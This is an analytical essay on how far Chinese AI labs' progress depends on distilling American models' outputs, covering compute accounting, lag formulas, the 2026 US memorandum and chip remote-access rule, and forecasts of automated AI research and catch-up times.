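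Distillation may save the most compute on experiments, because a good set of answers could let a developer skip some of the search for useful training data. It could have saved much less on R1's final reasoning training, which used little compute to begin with. DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours for R1 and R1-Zero together, about 5% of what V3 took. Labs have scaled up this stage since then, so distillation could now save more there. But a developer can't tell from a teacher model's answers how that model was trained, so it still has to run many of the same experiments.

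CNAS also infers a large benefit from the scale of the companies' campaigns, which it says would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. That is fair, but the campaigns may have been cheap enough to be worth running for a small gain. At $12 per million tokens, the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro's output in September 2026, MiniMax's tokens would have cost about $1.6 million to $3.9 million, or 1% to 3% of the $141 million the company spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. The real cost could differ a lot, but MiniMax wouldn't have needed a severalfold improvement to justify spending that much.

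A better argument is that Chinese labs lack a good alternative to American models' outputs. American labs pay companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI for solutions written by experts. CNAS notes that China's industry for this work is relatively undeveloped, which suggests that Chinese labs depend on American models for similar material. Millidge similarly says that Chinese labs distil from American models, while American labs distil from people. But he thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the work, and that labs use models because they are cheaper and less trouble.

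The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much Chinese labs depend on American models' answers. If the labs could replace them with experts' answers in a few months, distillation may have supplied much of their data without being necessary for their progress, mainly saving them money and time. If they couldn't, distillation would account for much more of that progress. Lambert's view allows for both cases, since he thinks copied answers can produce massive gains when a lab enters a new field where it has no training process of its own, such as advanced physics problems, where American models are far ahead.

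### Borrowed compute

The savings in these experiments look so large because they exclude the compute that DeepSeek used to train the teacher and Alibaba used to train the base model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on R1's examples took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, the model it built R1 on.

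Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A lab that can't buy enough chips can pay for answers from a model that another company trained on its own chips. Producing the answers takes relatively little computing. If Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, writing 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10²² operations, about 2% of V3's pre-training. The lab benefits mainly from the far larger amount of compute that went into making Claude good enough to be worth copying.

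This changes how to read the comparison of Chinese and American efficiency. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model with one unit of compute, using outputs from an American model that took ten units, and reaches a level that would have taken three units without those outputs. In the comparison, the lab would appear 3× more efficient even if its own methods were no better than anyone else's. Adding the American model's ten units to the lab's total would make the lab look very inefficient, which is also misleading, because the American company would have trained its model anyway. The 3× gain helps the lab compete with the American company, but it isn't evidence of better Chinese algorithms.

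The same problem affects American models. Lambert says the Olmo 3 project used millions of chip-hours and additional cloud credits to create synthetic data. The main training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. The chips differed, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but the sixfold saving in training tokens clearly leaves out a large amount of compute. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a trend of American developers building products on Chinese open models. These developers benefit from Chinese compute in much the same way.

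Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, but the new model can surpass the one it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. A Chinese lab could likewise overtake the American models it learns from by combining copied skills with its own training, though Lambert considers this unlikely.

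### What would measure the effect

Benchmark trends can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation, because other things changed at the same time. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. It cautions that "convergence does not establish causation". Most of the narrowing came well before Anthropic's disclosures, though some Chinese researchers were already training on OpenAI's answers by late 2024. DeepSeek also introduced new methods and reasoning training during the same period.

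Comparing scores on individual skills doesn't reveal much about distillation's effect either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in software and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could cause this pattern if technical skills are easier to copy, but so could a lab with limited resources choosing to work on the skills that customers pay for.

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, keeping everything else the same. CNAS describes this experiment but notes that outsiders lack the base model, the developer's own data and the distilled data. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

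The researchers would also have to decide whether to replace the distilled data, and with what. If they only removed it, they would measure everything the data contributed, including the benefit of having more good examples. If they replaced it with experts' answers, or with the best answers from the lab's own models, they would come closer to measuring how much the lab depends on American models, which could be much less. The researchers should also compare the models again after reinforcement learning, since Lambert and Millidge expect much of the initial difference to disappear by then.

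Researchers with an open-weight teacher and a fully documented base model could run a smaller version. DeepSeek has already done part of it by comparing distillation alone with reinforcement learning alone. It didn't test distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which leading labs use, but said that adding reinforcement learning could substantially improve the distilled models. Including that combination and repeating the comparison at several model sizes, with the same total compute for each method, would show whether a teacher helps less as models grow. The results still might not predict the effect on the largest models, or on tasks that take millions of tokens instead of thousands.

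## What follows for forecasts and for export policy?

Losing access to American models should set Chinese labs back if they keep up mainly by training on those models' outputs, but it should make little difference if they rely on their own methods. Losing access to chips would slow them in either case. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on where efficiency gains come from. Fast software progress makes it more likely that AI will speed up its own development once it can do AI research, but it raises that likelihood less if past gains depended on ever larger training runs.

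### What the United States did in 2026

On 23 April 2026, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. CNAS quotes its finding that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memo commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold those responsible to account, according to The Next Web. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A bill that a House committee had approved a day earlier would go further by creating a public list of the companies responsible and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's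 *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

In September, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies were concerned that the companies were gaining restricted capabilities faster and more cheaply, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The token count alone doesn't establish that, since DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

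The November measure concerned chips. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. For certain other chips, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January. But Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

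The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the new rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The rule's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models on American chips, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

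China rejected the accusations and the chip rule. Its embassy called the claim in NSTM-4 "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the chip rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

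### What each explanation predicts

The formula used earlier to compare Chinese and American efficiency can also predict what these measures would do. Rearranged, it gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio / relative efficiency) / ln(G)

where G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. Suppose the lag is seven months and G is 15, from 5× growth in training compute and 3× software progress. Three simple explanations fit that lag equally well:

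- **Own methods.** Chinese labs have a tenth of the compute but methods 2.1 times as efficient.
- **Distillation.** They have a tenth of the compute and ordinary methods, and American models' outputs cut the compute they need by 2.1×.
- **Access to chips.** They are no more efficient, but smuggled or rented chips that outsiders don't count reduce the true compute gap to 4.9×.

Suppose that Chinese labs' compute stays flat for a year while American compute grows 5×, or that Chinese labs lose all access to American models' outputs.

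| Explanation | Lag after a year without new chips | Lag of new models without American outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Own methods | 14 months | 7 months |
| Distillation | 14 months | 10 months |
| Access to chips | 14 months, or 17 if half of current compute also disappears | 7 months |

Whatever caused China's original lag, a year without new chips makes the compute gap grow fivefold. This adds seven months to the lag if software progress is 3× a year, or five months if it is 10×. A growing lag after the November rule would therefore not show that chips were the main source of earlier Chinese progress. The effect would also take time to appear, except where labs immediately lost access to rented chips.

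These are severe cases, because the rule requires licences and isn't a complete ban, China makes some chips of its own, and American companies can't block every disguised account. The calculation also assumes that Chinese methods keep improving at the same rate, but a chip shortage could speed up or slow down that improvement.

Distillation could partly offset a chip cut-off. CNAS points out that a lab can use American infrastructure to generate training data and save its own chips for other work. In the example, an additional 2× saving from distillation would recover about three months, though the lab would still need chips for its own training. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends further action on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

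Restricting access to American models would be the better test of the distillation explanation, but a clean test is unlikely. If the United States restricts chips and model outputs at the same time, either restriction could cause a longer lag. Chinese labs' existing models would also keep what they had already learned, so the effect Kratsios predicts would appear only in later models.

### Would losing American models be only a temporary setback?

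Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, argues that losing the ability to distil American models would hurt some Chinese labs more than others. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs and concluded that they distil mainly because they lack good data. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the company, as Google can with YouTube. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor, but the author expects suppliers to improve if there is demand, since the business is fairly easy to enter.

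The argument that expert data is replaceable is plausible, much more so than a similar claim about advanced chips. The essay's division between independent labs and large companies is less convincing. It treats Alibaba as a company Anthropic hadn't accused, but Anthropic has since accused it of the largest campaign of all. Records of how people use phones or watch videos are also a poor substitute for worked solutions to hard programming problems. Even a temporary setback could matter, because the labs would lag further behind until they found a replacement.

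The author also suggests that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind. The reason given, that a student model can't surpass its teacher, doesn't hold if the student's developer adds enough training of its own. A better reason comes from a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs, Reuters reported. If so, blocking distillation could hurt Chinese labs at first but push them to develop methods they would otherwise have neglected.

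### When AI does the research

Software progress also matters for forecasts of what happens when AI automates AI research. Better AI could do more research, which would produce still better AI. Forecasters call the fastest version of this feedback a *software intelligence explosion*, in which capabilities rise very quickly without much new hardware.

In Ho's account for Epoch AI, the key quantity is the *returns to research effort*, r. If all the research done so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r:

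efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

The threshold is 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, an efficiency gain lets a company run more or better AI researchers. In the simplest model, the amount of research done each month therefore rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, so it also takes longer unless efficiency has at least doubled in the meantime.

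| r | Efficiency gain when cumulative effort doubles | Time for the next doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2× | The same |
| 2 | 4× | Half as long |

If r is below 1, research difficulty grows faster than the AI researchers improve, so progress slows. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain.

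Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the yearly doublings of efficiency by the yearly doublings of cumulative research effort, so a faster measured rate of efficiency improvement makes acceleration look more likely. Suppose cumulative effort grew 4× a year, or two doublings. Then r is 0.79 if efficiency improved 3× a year (1.58 doublings), and 1.66, well above the threshold, if it improved 10× a year (3.32 doublings).

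Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that existing estimates of r assumed progress of 3× a year. He now favours 10× and expects the correction to raise r several-fold, although this formula raises it by a factor of only about 2.1. He isn't sure that progress was that fast before companies put so much effort into post-training. If it wasn't, the higher rate shouldn't be applied to the whole period of past research.

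### Gains that need more compute

Scale-dependent gains, by contrast, suggest that the estimates of r are too high. The estimates attribute all the efficiency gains to research effort, but some came from using existing methods in larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed amount of hardware couldn't make gains that way.

Forethought uses extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues to show how much this could matter. With the actual growth in training compute, efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, so only about 54% as many doublings would have happened. Multiplying the r of 1.66 above by 0.54 gives 0.89, which is below the threshold.

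That multiplication is only illustrative, because Forethought's figures concern how well models predict text, while Ho's 10× also covers data and post-training. Nearly all the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer, so without another change of that size, progress would be much slower than one doubling every 13 months.

AI researchers would need compute for experiments too. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

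If better data explains more of the past gains, this bottleneck is weaker. Ho suggests that AI might improve quickly by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, though data improvements could also depend on scale.

Forethought also makes an opposing argument, that larger training runs may make new kinds of methods worthwhile, so researchers with enough compute for runs of 10³² operations might find many improvements that don't work at 10²⁷. The past would then be a poor guide to r. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, and he expects compute to be a serious bottleneck. He still puts the chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at roughly 15%.

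### How long a lead lasts

When everyone can use new methods, developers with much less compute soon reach the same capability. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations at first, and a small group can never afford more than 10²⁴. The group has to wait until the required compute has fallen 100-fold.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.8× | 7.8 years |
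| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years |

Scher's median estimate of catch-up progress is 16×. A 3× rate falls to 1.8× if only 54% of its doublings are available at fixed compute.

The same numbers affect proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run at the cap in five years would match one using 243 times as much compute with today's methods, so the agreement's designers also wanted to restrict research. At 1.8× a year, the multiple would be only about 19, reducing the need for such restrictions. But scale dependence makes it harder to suppress new methods while allowing training runs to grow. A method that gives a 3× gain today might give 100× in a much larger run, where even a poor implementation would produce an obvious improvement.

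Secret methods and scale-dependent ones can both extend a lead. At G = 15, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is about ten months behind. If the leader also has a secret method that gives a 3× gain, the lag is 15 months. A published method has the same effect if it gives a 3× gain at the leader's scale but none at the follower's.

Chip controls can prolong a lead that comes from a scale-dependent method, because a follower can't benefit from the method until it has enough compute. They do little to prolong a lead that comes from a secret method, since they don't do much to stop someone from leaking it or another lab from discovering it. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect the capability a method produces, because a rival can train on the model's answers without knowing how the company built the model.

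Automated research could make these differences much larger. Suppose it doubled the pace of progress, so that the leader's effective compute grew 225× a year instead of 15×. If followers could use all the resulting methods, a seven-month lag would shrink to about three and a half months. If the methods stayed inside the leading company and the lag remained at seven months, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from about 5× to 24×. CNAS argues for acting against distillation soon, partly because AI-assisted research is approaching, and notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.
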